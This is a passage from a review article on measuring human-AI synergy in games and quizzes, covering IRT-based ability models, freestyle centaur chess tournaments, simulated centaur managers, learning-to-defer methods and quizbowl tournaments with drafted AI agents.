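where θᵢ is the person's solo ability and βⱼ the question's difficulty. With the AI, the probability is

1 / (1 + e^−(κᵢ − βⱼ − γⱼ)),

where κᵢ is the person's ability when working with AI and γⱼ is the change in the question's difficulty once the AI is there. The difference κᵢ − θᵢ is the person's boost. Three answers say very little about anyone's solo ability, so the method pulls each estimate towards the group average, and pulls harder when there is less data. Riedl and Weidmann accordingly draw conclusions about the whole group and none about individuals.

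A model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 overall and 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone. The second figure is probably more accurate because those people's solo ability was better measured. So people who do best alone also tend to do well with AI, but the two rankings differ. People who took more account of the AI's knowledge in their messages did better with it but no better alone, though this is a correlation and may reflect skill at writing prompts.

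GPT-4o raised accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. Riedl and Weidmann (2025) put the figures at 29 and 23 in an earlier version, so the estimates depend somewhat on the analysis. They call these gains synergy, but both figures measure augmentation. The raw averages also suggest synergy in the stricter sense, because teams with either model did better than the stronger party alone. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. On questions that the person and the AI were each likely to get wrong alone, teams scored 4.6 points higher (0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by following whichever of the two was more likely to be right.

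Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received fixed AI advice with no conversation. The original analysis had found that teams beat both people and the AI. The new analysis found that the gains came almost entirely from questions the AI got right, and that teams did worse than unaided people on every question it got wrong. Riedl and Weidmann then treated the questions as a random sample of possible questions. The teams' advantage over the better of the two, people or AI, held up in two tasks of judging the sentiment of texts but disappeared in a test of logical reasoning. The original result for logical reasoning may therefore hold only for the questions used.

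The method carries over to games fairly directly because it models a person answering a question with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating the question as the opponent. An evaluator can give each person one rating for playing alone and another for playing with the agent, and give each opponent a strength that can shift when it faces a team. Treating opponents and starting positions as random samples then widens the interval to account for untested ones. The published analysis does not test this approach on games, and its quiz questions do not adapt to the player as an opponent might.

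When people and agents are separate members of a team, the evaluator has to change who plays with whom to see what each contributes. Suppose two people each play with two agents against the same opponents.

| | With agent X | With agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 50% |
| Ben | 55% | 45% |

Anna adds 5 points more than Ben with either agent, and X adds 10 more than Y with either person, so each member's contribution is the same whoever the partner is. If Ben and Y scored 60% instead, Ben would be 10 points better than Anna with Y and 5 worse with X, so his contribution would depend on his partner. An experiment in which Anna always plays with X and Ben always plays with Y can't separate the effects of the people from those of the agents. Riedl and Weidmann's study has a milder version of this problem. Each person worked with only one language model, so the data can't show whether some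 people suit one model better than another.

### Workload, trust and fluency

In many experiments, players also report how the teamwork felt. On the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, they rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and these ratings combine into a score from 0 to 100. On trust and fluency questionnaires, players usually rate how much they agree with statements such as "The team worked smoothly together", often on a scale from 1 to 7.

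These answers can differ from the match results. In MARL-BattleGrounds, the expert won two of three games beside agents but rated fluency and trust at 1 out of 7. Their workload score was 57.5, compared with 22.5 when they controlled a whole team alone. This expert was only one person and had also designed the game. However, Hawili and colleagues point to a similar finding in Hanabi, where people rated a learned teammate far below a rule-based one although scores did not differ.

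Good ratings aren't reliable evidence either. A player who accepts every suggestion an agent makes has easy work and an uninterrupted game, and may report complete trust. But the team's score is then just the agent's score, with no synergy, because the player corrects none of the agent's mistakes. High trust is useful only if the agent deserves it, which can be established from the match results but not from the questionnaire.

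Ratings measure things that a short series of matches may miss. A workload rating of 57.5 might be bearable for three games but not for an eight-hour shift of watching drones, and people who dislike an agent may stop using it when the experiment ends. An evaluator who cares about long-term use should test for both by running longer sessions and recording whether scores fall and whether people keep the agent switched on.

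## A person decides with an engine's help: chess

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov introduced Advanced Chess, in which a player consults a chess engine during the game and makes the final decision. Chess players call such a person a centaur. Ciancarini and Pareschi write that the engine would calculate tactics and catch mistakes, while the person would judge positions, suggest moves and plan ahead. But when both players have an engine, the result can't show whether either would beat an engine playing alone.

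### The freestyle tournaments

Between 2005 and 2008, ChessBase's online server hosted eight "freestyle" tournaments that people, engines and centaurs could all enter. Entrants could use any help they liked, including computers, books, friends and grandmasters, or leave an engine to play by itself. Most events had an eight-round main tournament, and the best entries went on to a final stage.

Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer developed by the tournament's sponsor, was the favourite in 2005. According to ChessBase's *Hydra unbeatable in Abu Dhabi* (2004), a 16-processor version had beaten Shredder, a program with several world titles, by 5.5 to 2.5. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that this version played alone in the freestyle event and scored only 3.5 out of 8. A 32-processor version with human help scored 4, but its operators had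 installed it two days earlier and had not fully tested it. An unknown entry called ZackS came first with 6.5.

When four entries remained in the tournament, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet. Four days later, an entry called ZackS won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against a grandmaster who had computers and a strong human teammate. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified ZackS as two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with national ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary PCs.

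In *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen and Cramton (2005) explained that they usually narrowed their choice to three moves or fewer, relying on their own experience or on moves that their engines agreed on. Each then explored different lines, and they compared the results from their two main engines. They also prepared openings in depth. In the decisive game, they followed a line from a recent correspondence game and reached move 16 with more time than they had started with, because the clock added seconds for each move. Their opponent had used several minutes by then. Seven moves later, they rejected the move that nearly all their engines ranked first, because they thought another would force the opponent's queen onto a worse square. They won, but one game can't show that their move was better than the engines' choice.

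In the next event, the main tournament had 146 entrants and less thinking time, and the programmer Vigi Varkey won it by letting the engine Rybka play alone on a single PC. Rybka scored 7.5 out of 8, one and a half points ahead of everyone else, including Hydra on 64 processors. Only two of about thirty titled players reached the final. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who played in the series, reports these results in *Freestyle tournament* (Nickel, 2006).

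| Event | Champion | Minutes per player | Engines playing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 2005 | ZackS: two amateurs, three PCs | 60 | Hydra scored 3.5 out of 8 and went out |
| 2nd, 2006 | Zor_champ: Hydra | 45 | One won the main tournament, and four of eight finalists were engines |
| 4th, 2006 | Xakru: two players, up to four computers | 60 | Two of ten finalists, each a point behind the champion |
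| 6th, 2007 | Rajlich: Rybka's programmer and a second international master | 60 | One won the main tournament, and five of ten qualifiers were engines |

The Rajlich team also won the third event, with a grandmaster's help. Nickel's *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (2006) credits the players' positional ideas, not their hardware, for the deciding games. But people also caused many of the mistakes. One finalist twice moved a piece to the wrong square with the mouse, and the first error turned an equal position into a lost one. Another centaur, Anson Williams, won the seventh event, according to ChessBase.

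### Whether centaurs beat the best engines

Shoresh and Loewenstein write that a centaur consistently took first place in these tournaments. The second event may be an exception. Previewing the final, Nickel counted four pure engines among the eight finalists and named the other four as centaurs, which leaves Zor_champ among the engines. But a year later, in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), Nickel wrote as if no engine playing alone had yet won a title. If Hydra played that final unaided, Shoresh and Loewenstein's claim is wrong.

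The number of champions is a poor measure because it depends on how many entries of each kind took part. In the second event, only 24 entrants, or 16%, let an engine play alone throughout, yet engines took half the places in the final. In the sixth, engines made up about half of the field and half of the qualifiers. Centaurs did better in the fourth event. According to Nickel (2006), in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*, engines took only two of the ten places, although Dagh Nielsen, the runner-up, estimated that they were 30% to 50% of the entrants. So centaurs were not generally more likely than engines to get through the main tournament.

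They did better in the finals. The clearest evidence comes from the sixth tournament, for which *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) gives every result. Four finalists had qualified as engines and apparently continued that way, while five others played as centaurs. In the 20 games between these two groups, the centaurs won seven, lost one and drew twelve. Their score of 65% is equivalent to an advantage of about 108 Elo points. The 95% interval for the score is roughly 53% to 77% if the games are treated as independent, but they are not quite independent because the same few entries played all of them. The tenth finalist, Klosterfrau, which tied for second, belongs to neither group because its human player took part in only two of its nine games.

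Centaurs with far smaller machines finished ahead of the engine Mission Control in that final, so more hardware does not explain their success. Mission Control ran on 32 processors and had won the main tournament, but it came sixth in the final. Its first-round loss shows how a person could beat it. The opposing centaur, Flyingfatman, steered the game into a sharp opening and on move 21 played a fairly new move that was missing from the engine's opening book, its store of prepared moves. The engine kept playing quickly when it needed to search for longer. Three moves later the centaur set up an attack that depended on a sacrifice on move 30, further ahead than the engine had searched.

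Varkey's engine seems to have declined in the same way. Nickel's rating list gives it a score of 70% from 15 games, or 10.5 points. If it played eight of those games in the main tournament and seven in the final, it scored 3 points out of 7 in the final. Nickel points out that Mission Control surprised its opponents in the main tournament, whereas everyone could prepare for it before the final. The centaurs' advantage may therefore have come largely from studying a known opponent. People also prepared the engines that played alone. Mission Control's operator attributed its improvement over the previous event partly to a better opening book and fewer software bugs.

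Other differences make the comparison less fair. ZackS and Xakru consulted several engines, and nobody tested whether those engines would have done as well by majority vote. Nielsen doubted that his team would have had much chance in the fourth final without a faster computer lent by Rybka's programmer. Centaurs in the second event also sometimes analysed for eight hours without a break, and many of the 25 entrants who switched between centaur and engine play did so to escape the stress. The organisers lengthened the games afterwards to give people more time to think, but engines still took half the places in the sixth final.

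No event tested each team's own engine without help. The closest thing to such a test came by accident, when ZackS returned for the second event with Shredder playing alone from a specially prepared book and missed the final, according to ChessBase's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess*. This result fits the view that the two amateurs had added something in 2005, but the opposition was also stronger by then because of Rybka. The tournaments give fairly good evidence that some centaurs were better than the engines they met in finals, but much weaker evidence that centaurs in general were better than their own engines.

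### Which people did well

If two amateurs could beat grandmasters, ordinary chess skill might no longer matter. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested this with records from every official centaur and engine tournament up to 2017. They identified 112 players with international chess ratings and also collected their ordinary tournament games. The main analysis covered 4,929 ordinary games, 905 centaur games and 122 engine games. In engine games the program chose every move, but a person had selected the program, adjusted its settings and supplied its opening book.

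Krakowski and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the chances of a win, draw or loss changed with the player's rating, holding constant the opponent's rating, colour, age, thinking time and other factors. In ordinary chess, an extra 183 rating points (one standard deviation) raised the chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur chess, the same increase in rating had no detectable effect on the chance of winning and lowered the chance of losing by about 2 percentage points. In engine chess, it had no detectable effect on either chance.

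Krakowski and colleagues conclude that engines made traditional chess skill obsolete in these formats. That goes slightly too far for centaur chess, where this skill seems to have kept a little of its value. Besides the small protection against losing, players still won less often against higher-rated opponents, although the coefficient was only a tenth as large as in ordinary chess.

The strength of the engine did not predict results either. The engines in the sample had an average rating of 3,155, well above any human player's, and anyone could download a leading one free or for about $60. When nearly everyone can have a similar engine, it gives nobody much advantage. A player who switched to a weak engine might still have lost more games.

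Past success in the same format did predict results. A player one standard deviation better at centaur chess had a 7.6-point higher chance of winning a centaur game, and a similar difference in engine chess lowered the chance of losing by 8.4 points. The engine chess result is fragile because it rests on few games, and it was no longer statistically significant in the 74 games for which the engine's rating was known. Predicting success from earlier success is somewhat circular, so Krakowski and colleagues also counted how many different engines each player had used. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games.

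Skill at centaur chess was unrelated to ordinary chess skill, and skill at engine chess was, if anything, negatively related to it (p = 0.06, from 84 games). Krakowski and colleagues traced the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, with an average of 1,994, about the level of a good club player. The average rating in centaur events fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014, but the centaur findings also held in the games from 2005 to 2008, which suggests that they weren't simply due to strong players no longer entering.

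Krakowski and colleagues think the skills that matter are choosing an engine, tuning it to exploit an opponent's engine and building its opening book, but they have little direct evidence for this. After an extensive search, they found no source that explained exactly how people add value in engine tournaments, perhaps because competitors keep their settings secret. They also compared only people who had engines. The comparison suggests that some people were better partners for an engine than others, but the worst partners may have made their engines weaker, and even the best may only have avoided weakening theirs.

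### What people add to current engines

In remarks from February 2026 quoted in *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that for 15 or 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, a person checking an engine's output could beat any person or engine alone. That period "at some point ended, and then it's just the machine". Amodei overstates how long centaurs were ahead, since engines playing alone won two main tournaments within ten years of Deep Blue's match. His claim that people no longer add anything is plausible for choosing individual moves. The games that Krakowski and colleagues studied all predate the neural networks that now help the strongest engines evaluate positions, so a person today has less to correct than the centaurs in those games did.

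Draw rates also suggest that there is less left to correct. In Krakowski and colleagues' sample, 39% of ordinary games ended in draws, compared with 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. Serious mistakes were about a sixth as frequent in centaur games as in ordinary ones. The higher draw rate in engine games might mean that centaurs found winning ideas that engines missed, or that they introduced losing mistakes. It might also reflect timing, since engines had improved a great deal by 2014, when the engine tournaments began, nine years after the first centaur events.

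Correspondence chess should be the best place to look for a remaining human contribution. Its international federation allows engines, and players have days to think about each move, so time pressure and mouse slips matter much less. But most games between its top players now end in draws, which makes any human contribution very hard to measure. Suppose a centaur playing against an engine draws 96% of games, wins 3% and loses 1%. It scores only 51%, an advantage of 7 Elo points, and detecting that advantage with the usual 80% power would take about 780 games. A high draw rate is therefore consistent with either a small human contribution or none.

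Strong correspondence players who entered the freestyle events believed that they contributed. Roman Chytilek, a correspondence grandmaster and half of the Xakru team, credited the team's 2006 win to knowing where engines go wrong and keeping the position as confusing as possible. Nickel was more cautious. He called the centaurs' dominance in that final "clear, but lucky", because one of the two engines lost its last game and would have tied for first had it won. Both were talking about engines much weaker than today's, and knowing an engine's weaknesses becomes less useful as its developers fix them.

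Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that the human contribution can move elsewhere as engines improve, rather than disappear. They propose a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between the tasks where adding a person improves the result and those where the stronger party would do at least as well alone. The boundary shifts with the relative strength of the person and the engine, how they divide the work, and who has the final say.

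Suppose a player replaces the engine's choice five times per game. With an early engine, three of the changes might be improvements and two mistakes. With a much stronger engine, one might be an improvement and four mistakes. If all the changes matter equally, replacing moves helps with the early engine but does harm with the stronger one, so the player should leave the stronger engine's moves alone. The player may still help by choosing an opening that suits the engine or by preparing for a particular opponent. If engines become better at those tasks too, the player should leave them to the engine as well.

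This account fits the history well. ZackS overruled its engines during play, while Varkey's contribution ended before the first move. But Ciancarini and Pareschi developed the idea to interpret the literature and did not test it. It can also explain almost any result, because a failure to find synergy at one task can always mean that the boundary has moved past that task. To test the idea, an experimenter could pair the same people with engines of increasing strength and let them choose moves in some games and only openings in others. If the idea is right, people's help with moves should become harmful before their help with openings does. Shoresh and Loewenstein covered part of this with simulated centaurs, varying the strength of one partner while a program chose between the two partners' moves.

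Few researchers are running such experiments with people. Ciancarini and Pareschi found 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023, of which seven were on human-AI synergy. Those seven mostly used conventional engines, and none used a language model, although 28 of the 84 groups studied language models playing or analysing chess. Language models are worse than engines at choosing moves, but they can discuss a plan in words, which might help a person decide when to overrule an engine. They can also give fluent explanations that are wrong. An experiment could test which effect is larger by giving the same people an engine with and without a language model.

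## Choosing between the person's move and the agent's

Suppose a person and an agent each propose a move in 100 positions. The person is right in 60, the agent in 80, and both in 50, so only the person is right in 10, only the agent in 30, and neither in 10. Always choosing the better move would give 50 + 10 + 30 = 90 right moves. Flipping a coin at each disagreement would give 50 + ½ × 40 = 70 on average, which is worse than the 80 from always following the agent.

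The agent has the right move in 30 of the 40 positions where only the person or only the agent is right, so a chooser must get more than 30 of these 40 right to beat the agent. A chooser who recognises the right move 80% of the time, whoever proposed it, accepts 8 of the person's 10 good moves but rejects 6 of the agent's 30, for a score of 82. At 70%, the chooser accepts 7 of the person's good moves but rejects 9 of the agent's, for a score of 78.

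A bigger skill gap makes choosing much harder. If the agent improves to 95 and both are right in 58 positions, only the person is right in 2 and only the agent in 37. The chooser now has to get at least 38 of those 39 right for the team to beat the agent alone. The 80% chooser used to add 2 points to the agent's score, but now the team scores about 89, almost 6 points below the agent.

The possible gain also depends on how much the person's and the agent's errors overlap. If the agent were right wherever the person was, the person's 60 correct moves would add nothing to the agent's 80. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses "opportunity" for the cases where the person could correct the agent. It measures overlap by the excess joint error, which is the share of cases both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were unrelated. In the first example, this is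 10% − (40% × 20%) = 2 percentage points. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that in forecasting tasks, current models often don't meet the conditions on overlap needed for a gain, and that prompting them to make different errors from people helped little.

Showing a person the agent's move can reduce the possible gain from choosing between their moves without changing the person's accuracy. Suppose that after seeing the agent's move, the person is right in 55 of the 80 positions where the agent is right and in 5 of the 20 where it is wrong. The person still scores 60, but the best possible team score falls from 90 to 85. Experimenters can detect this by recording the person's choice before showing the agent's, as *AI, Take the Wheel* does in trivia.

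### Why a game is harder than a quiz

Unlike the right answer to a quiz question, the best move in chess can depend on which teammate makes the team's next move. Suppose a sharp move wins if the team finds a difficult follow-up and loses otherwise, while a safe move wins 70% of the time. The agent always finds the follow-up, and the person finds it 40% of the time. If the agent makes the team's next move with probability p, the sharp move wins with probability p + 0.4(1 − p), so it is better than the safe move only when p is more than one half.

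In reinforcement learning, Q^π(s, a) is the expected result of playing action a in state s and then following policy π. A chess engine estimates this value assuming that strong play will follow. A team needs the value under its own future play, including its mistakes. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that engine evaluations are often of little practical use to people, because they depend on precise sequences of moves that most players can't carry out.

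*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with teams of two chess programs. Before each move, a coin flip decided which partner would make it, and the partners could not consult. The weak partner in each team was a version of Maia trained to imitate human players rated 1100 on the website Lichess. One team's strong partner was Leela, an open-source program that learned chess by playing itself, as AlphaZero did. The other team's strong partner looked two half-moves ahead and averaged over which partner might be moving.

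This partner-aware program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, but its team scored 66.5% against Leela's team. The program's own moves lost slightly more winning probability than Leela's (1.37 percentage points per move compared with 1.16), but its weak partner lost 3.37 points per move while Leela's lost 4.21. Some of the difference between the partners came from the program setting traps for the opposing Maia, so the score overstates how much the program helped its own partner. The program also had models of all the other players. When the weak partner imitated one of 23 individual players and the program had only a generic model of that person, its median score fell to 53.3%.

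### A simulated centaur

The human in a centaur team proposes a move and then chooses between it and the engine's. Shoresh and Loewenstein separated these jobs to study the choice. A version of Maia rated 1900 stood in for the person, and Leela was the engine. When the two programs proposed different moves, a third program, the manager, picked one. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish.

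In the main experiment, Shoresh and Loewenstein used a weak version of Leela, about as strong as Maia, and compared several managers. One chose moves by coin flip, and its team scored between Maia and Leela. The "expert" manager, a stronger version of Stockfish, picked whichever of the two proposed moves it rated higher. They also trained a manager from game results and built an "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game.

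| Who chose the moves | Score | Difference from Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −0.048 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | 0 |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 | +0.078 |
| Expert manager, best result from deeper search | 0.501 | +0.102 |
| Trained manager | 0.5435 | +0.144 |
| Oracle | 0.799 | +0.400 |

The trained manager's gain over Maia is equivalent to about 100 Elo points. Searching to depth 15 makes Stockfish a far stronger player, but it helped the expert manager much less than that added strength would suggest.

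The trained manager sees only the position, not the two proposed moves. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein first had the team play a set of games under the current manager and recorded every position where Maia and Leela disagreed. From each of these positions, they played the game out twice, once after Maia's move and once after Leela's, with the current manager making all the later choices. They used the results to estimate which partner's move was better for the team. They trained a neural network to pick that partner from the position, made it the new manager and repeated the process.

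This training takes the team's later mistakes into account, whereas the expert manager's evaluation assumes that Stockfish itself will play the remaining moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this "curse of knowledge" probably explains why the expert did worse. The results from Hamade and colleagues make that plausible, but the trained manager may also have done better because it had learned from games against a particular opponent, while the expert relied on a general evaluation. An expert manager that played out each move with the real team and an unfamiliar opponent would help separate the two explanations.

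Shoresh and Loewenstein also looked for a simple rule in the trained manager's choices. The manager tended to pick Maia later in the game and when the opponent had fewer pieces, but no single feature of the position separated its choices well. A second neural network that used only such features still scored 0.47. A logistic regression, which bases its choice on a weighted sum of the features, picked the same partner every time. So, at least for this pair, a human centaur could not have matched the manager by memorising a rule such as "trust the engine when pieces are under attack".

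### When the machine is much stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with three increasingly strong versions of Leela, keeping Maia the same. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. With the smallest gap between the partners, both managers' teams still beat Leela alone, and the expert now did better than the trained manager. With the two larger gaps, neither manager's team beat Leela alone. The oracle's team beat Leela alone at all three levels.

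The oracle rarely picked the weaker partner's move, which suggests that a few decisions accounted for most of the possible gain. Such decisions are hard to learn from examples. If Maia's move is better in 2 of every 100 disagreements, a manager that always picks Leela's is right 98% of the time, and the training data contain very few examples of when to pick Maia's. More training might have helped, since Shoresh and Loewenstein trained the manager in the first of these experiments about as much as the original one. The opponents also changed along with Leela, so the skill gap may not account for the whole decline.

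### How much the simulation shows

The oracle's score is weak evidence about what a real chooser could achieve, because the oracle has access to the opponent's future replies. At each disagreement, it plays out both moves to the end of the game against a model of the opponent, with the stronger partner making the team's later moves, and picks the move with the better result. Suppose each move leads to a win 40% of the time, depending on later play that nobody could foresee. If the players' replies are predictable, an oracle that has both results in advance wins whenever at least one of the two continuations wins, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time, and it gets another chance at the next disagreement.

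An oracle could therefore produce a large gain even for a team of two similar machines. Testing an oracle on such a team would show how much of the 0.799 comes from combining human-like play with machine play. Without that test, the fact that the oracle's gain persists against a much stronger Leela doesn't establish that people can add much to a much stronger engine.

At its deepest search, the expert manager would have scored 0.942 by playing its own moves, nearly twice what its team scored. Shoresh and Loewenstein count the team's result as synergy because it beat Maia and Leela, but a fair test must also require the team to beat the manager playing alone. The trained manager passes this test more easily, since it can only choose between partners and cannot propose a move.

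No people played in the experiment. Maia matches more than half of human moves, and in this experiment it favoured captures, checks and castling, as people tend to. But it did not avoid backward moves the way people do, and it chose each move without searching ahead. A person may calculate several moves deep, follow a plan across many turns or change their mind after seeing the engine's move. The experiment shows that a program can learn to combine two comparably strong programs, but it does not show that a human centaur can do so.

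In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) asked 21 chess players to play "hand-and-brain" chess with a 1500-rated Maia. One partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it. The players picked their own role before every move and switched on 405 of 1,167 moves. Some let Maia name the piece when they had too many options, and others named it themselves to limit the damage Maia could do. One player became much more cautious after an early move by Maia lost a knight.

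After a switch, the expected loss in the engine's evaluation of the position was 28.8% higher than when players kept their role. Switching may have disrupted their thinking, or they may have switched when they were already in difficulty. The researchers found no significant difference in how critical the positions were beforehand, but that measure could miss what a particular player finds hard. The players won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4 against programs of roughly their own rating. Without games in which the same players and Maia each played alone, those results can't show that the team did better than either would have alone.

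### Learning who should decide

"Learning to defer" means learning a rule that assigns each decision to either a person or a program. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) shows that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to let the person decide if they are more likely to be right than the probability the program assigns to its own top answer. If the program gives its top answer a 70% probability and people like this one are right 75% of the time in similar cases, the person should decide. Like Shoresh and Loewenstein's trained manager, the rule has to work without access to the person's answer.

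The probabilities can change during a long session because people make more errors as they tire. Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026) account for this in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* by including the person's accumulated workload when deciding who should act. Their method beat earlier ones on several datasets of separate decisions. Players also tire during long matches, but there each decision affects later ones.

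Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, extended the idea to tasks of that kind. They treat the problem as two layers of decisions, first who acts and then what action that player takes. They proved that their learning method's average shortfall from the best possible switching rule shrinks towards zero as it gains experience. But this guarantee concerns the long run, and a person may not play enough games with an agent for the shortfall to become small.

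Handing over control can itself make people play worse. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, therefore use two stages to train the rule that decides who has control. The first uses records of people acting alone, and the second uses episodes in which control switches back and forth, so the rule can adjust to the effect of switching. The rule gives control to whichever party leads to the lower expected total cost, including the cost of taking over. The method outperformed several alternatives in a simulated driving task.

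Some recent language models can make a simple version of this choice without special training. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) placed a model and a person in the same small maze. The team succeeded if either reached the target. On each turn, the model either moved itself or passed the move to the person, usually with a suggested direction. When the model's route was shorter or the routes were equal, GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B always began by moving themselves. When the person's route was two steps shorter, they involved the person 82.5% of the time. Command R, which solved only 22% of the mazes alone, was not selective in this way.

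The human players were four of the researchers, and the maze had no opponent. The maze also made the comparison unusually easy, because the model had the whole map and could calculate both distances. In chess, there is no such direct way to measure whether the person or the engine will choose better.

### Advising only when advice helps

An agent that can't make the final decision can still choose when to offer advice. In the first example, suppose the agent suggests its move in all 40 positions where exactly one party is right, and the person accepts 70% of its suggestions, good or bad. The person gains 21 correct moves and loses 7, for a score of 60 + 21 − 7 = 74. If the agent could recognise half of the positions where its advice would do harm and stay silent, the person would score 77.5.

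*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) also reports that constant advice was best when the person accepted every helpful suggestion and no others, and considering suggestions took no time or effort. Selective advice was better when the person judged suggestions imperfectly. In a large experiment described in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) found that people made better decisions when a program advised them only when advice was likely to help than when it followed a fixed policy.

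In a game, the agent also has to consider what the person will do after taking the advice. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, studied an assistant that may replace only a limited number of a chess player's moves. They define the benefit of replacing a move as

Δ(s, a) = Q^H(s, a) − V^H(s),

where Q^H(s, a) is the expected result if the assistant plays move a in position s and the person then continues alone, and V^H(s) is the expected result if the person plays on without help. If the assistant can step in only once, it should do so where Δ is largest. The researchers estimated both values with a neural network trained on 256 million positions from Lichess games.

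In simulations with one replaced move, choosing the move with the highest Q^H beat choosing Stockfish's top move by over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and by about 0.3 for players rated 2400. When the assistant could step in repeatedly, the method based on human play was ahead for 800-rated players even when the assistant made half the moves, but for 2400-rated players it was ahead only up to about 5% of moves. Stockfish's moves work better when Stockfish will also make many of the later moves.

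Narayanan and colleagues then tested the idea in 600 games with 20 real players. Each game began just after a human move, a Stockfish move or a move chosen for its expected result under human play, and the player continued from there. For players rated below 2000, the moves chosen for their expected result under human play led to significantly better results than either the human or the Stockfish moves. For stronger players, they did no better than Stockfish's.

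The researchers chose positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 percentage points, so these gains are much larger than players would see in ordinary games. The players also could not refuse the move. Stockfish never played a whole game alone, and would surely have done better than its human partners if it had. The study is good evidence that the best advice depends on who receives it, but it measures augmentation rather than synergy.

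### Letting the person choose from a shorter list

Another approach avoids having to decide whom to trust. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had an agent remove the options it rated poorly and required a person to choose from the rest. They tested this with 1,600 people, who played 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire. At each step, the player picks one burning tile on a 10 × 10 map to put out, and the fire may then spread from the others.

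The agent gives each burning tile a score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The player can choose only tiles that score within a set distance ε of the best one, apart from a small random adjustment. If ε is 0, the agent in effect makes the decision, and if ε is 1, the player can choose any burning tile. Values around 0.1 gave the best results. On a measure based on how many tiles caught fire, players with this help did 29.65% better than players alone and 2.31% better than the agent alone.

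This is one of the few sequential experiments with real people to report synergy, although the gain over the agent is small. Straitouri and colleagues tried dozens of values of ε and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate the gain. However, the teams beat the agent alone at several values, and the difference was statistically significant for a group of neighbouring values. Having a program choose at random from the same shortened lists would help show how much of the gain comes from the players' judgement.

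The method suits a large skill gap because the person decides only between options that the agent rates as nearly equal. If the agent's ratings are accurate, a poor choice does little harm, and the person can still contribute something that the ratings leave out. But the fire does not adapt to the agent's weaknesses as a human or computer opponent might. If an opponent exploits a situation that the agent misjudges, the agent could remove the only move that would prevent a loss, and the person could not restore it.

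## Agents as advisers in trivia and Diplomacy

A player can use an agent's help in two ways. In delegation, the player lets the agent act without first seeing what it will do. In adoption, the player sees the agent's suggestion and then accepts or rejects it. A player can err by following the agent when it is wrong (over-reliance) or ignoring it when it is right (under-reliance). *AI, Take the Wheel* measured delegation and adoption with the same players in two trivia tournaments. The tournaments took place in June 2025, according to the organisers' page, QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*.

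### The quizbowl tournaments

The game was quizbowl, in which two teams hear a question that begins with obscure clues and gets easier. Any player may buzz in at any point. A correct answer earns 10 points, while a wrong answer before the end of the question costs 5 and bars the player's team from answering that question again. The team that answers correctly gets a three-part bonus question, with each part worth 10 points. Each of the 24 matches had 20 of these rounds.

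The 23 experienced players formed nine teams of up to three. Each team drafted two of the 16 agents, and the lowest-scoring team usually chose first. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy on the tournament questions ranged from 30% to 80%, but players knew them only by nicknames such as Magicarp and had to judge them by watching them play. The players judged them fairly well. In the in-person tournament, the rank correlation between how highly teams drafted an agent and how many points it earned was 0.76. It was 0.57 online, which was not statistically significant with only eight agents.

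Teams delegated to agents on the opening questions, where agents could buzz in without asking anyone. A team could mute an agent before any question. A muted agent could not buzz in for the rest of the match, but the team could still see its advice on bonus questions. Given a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

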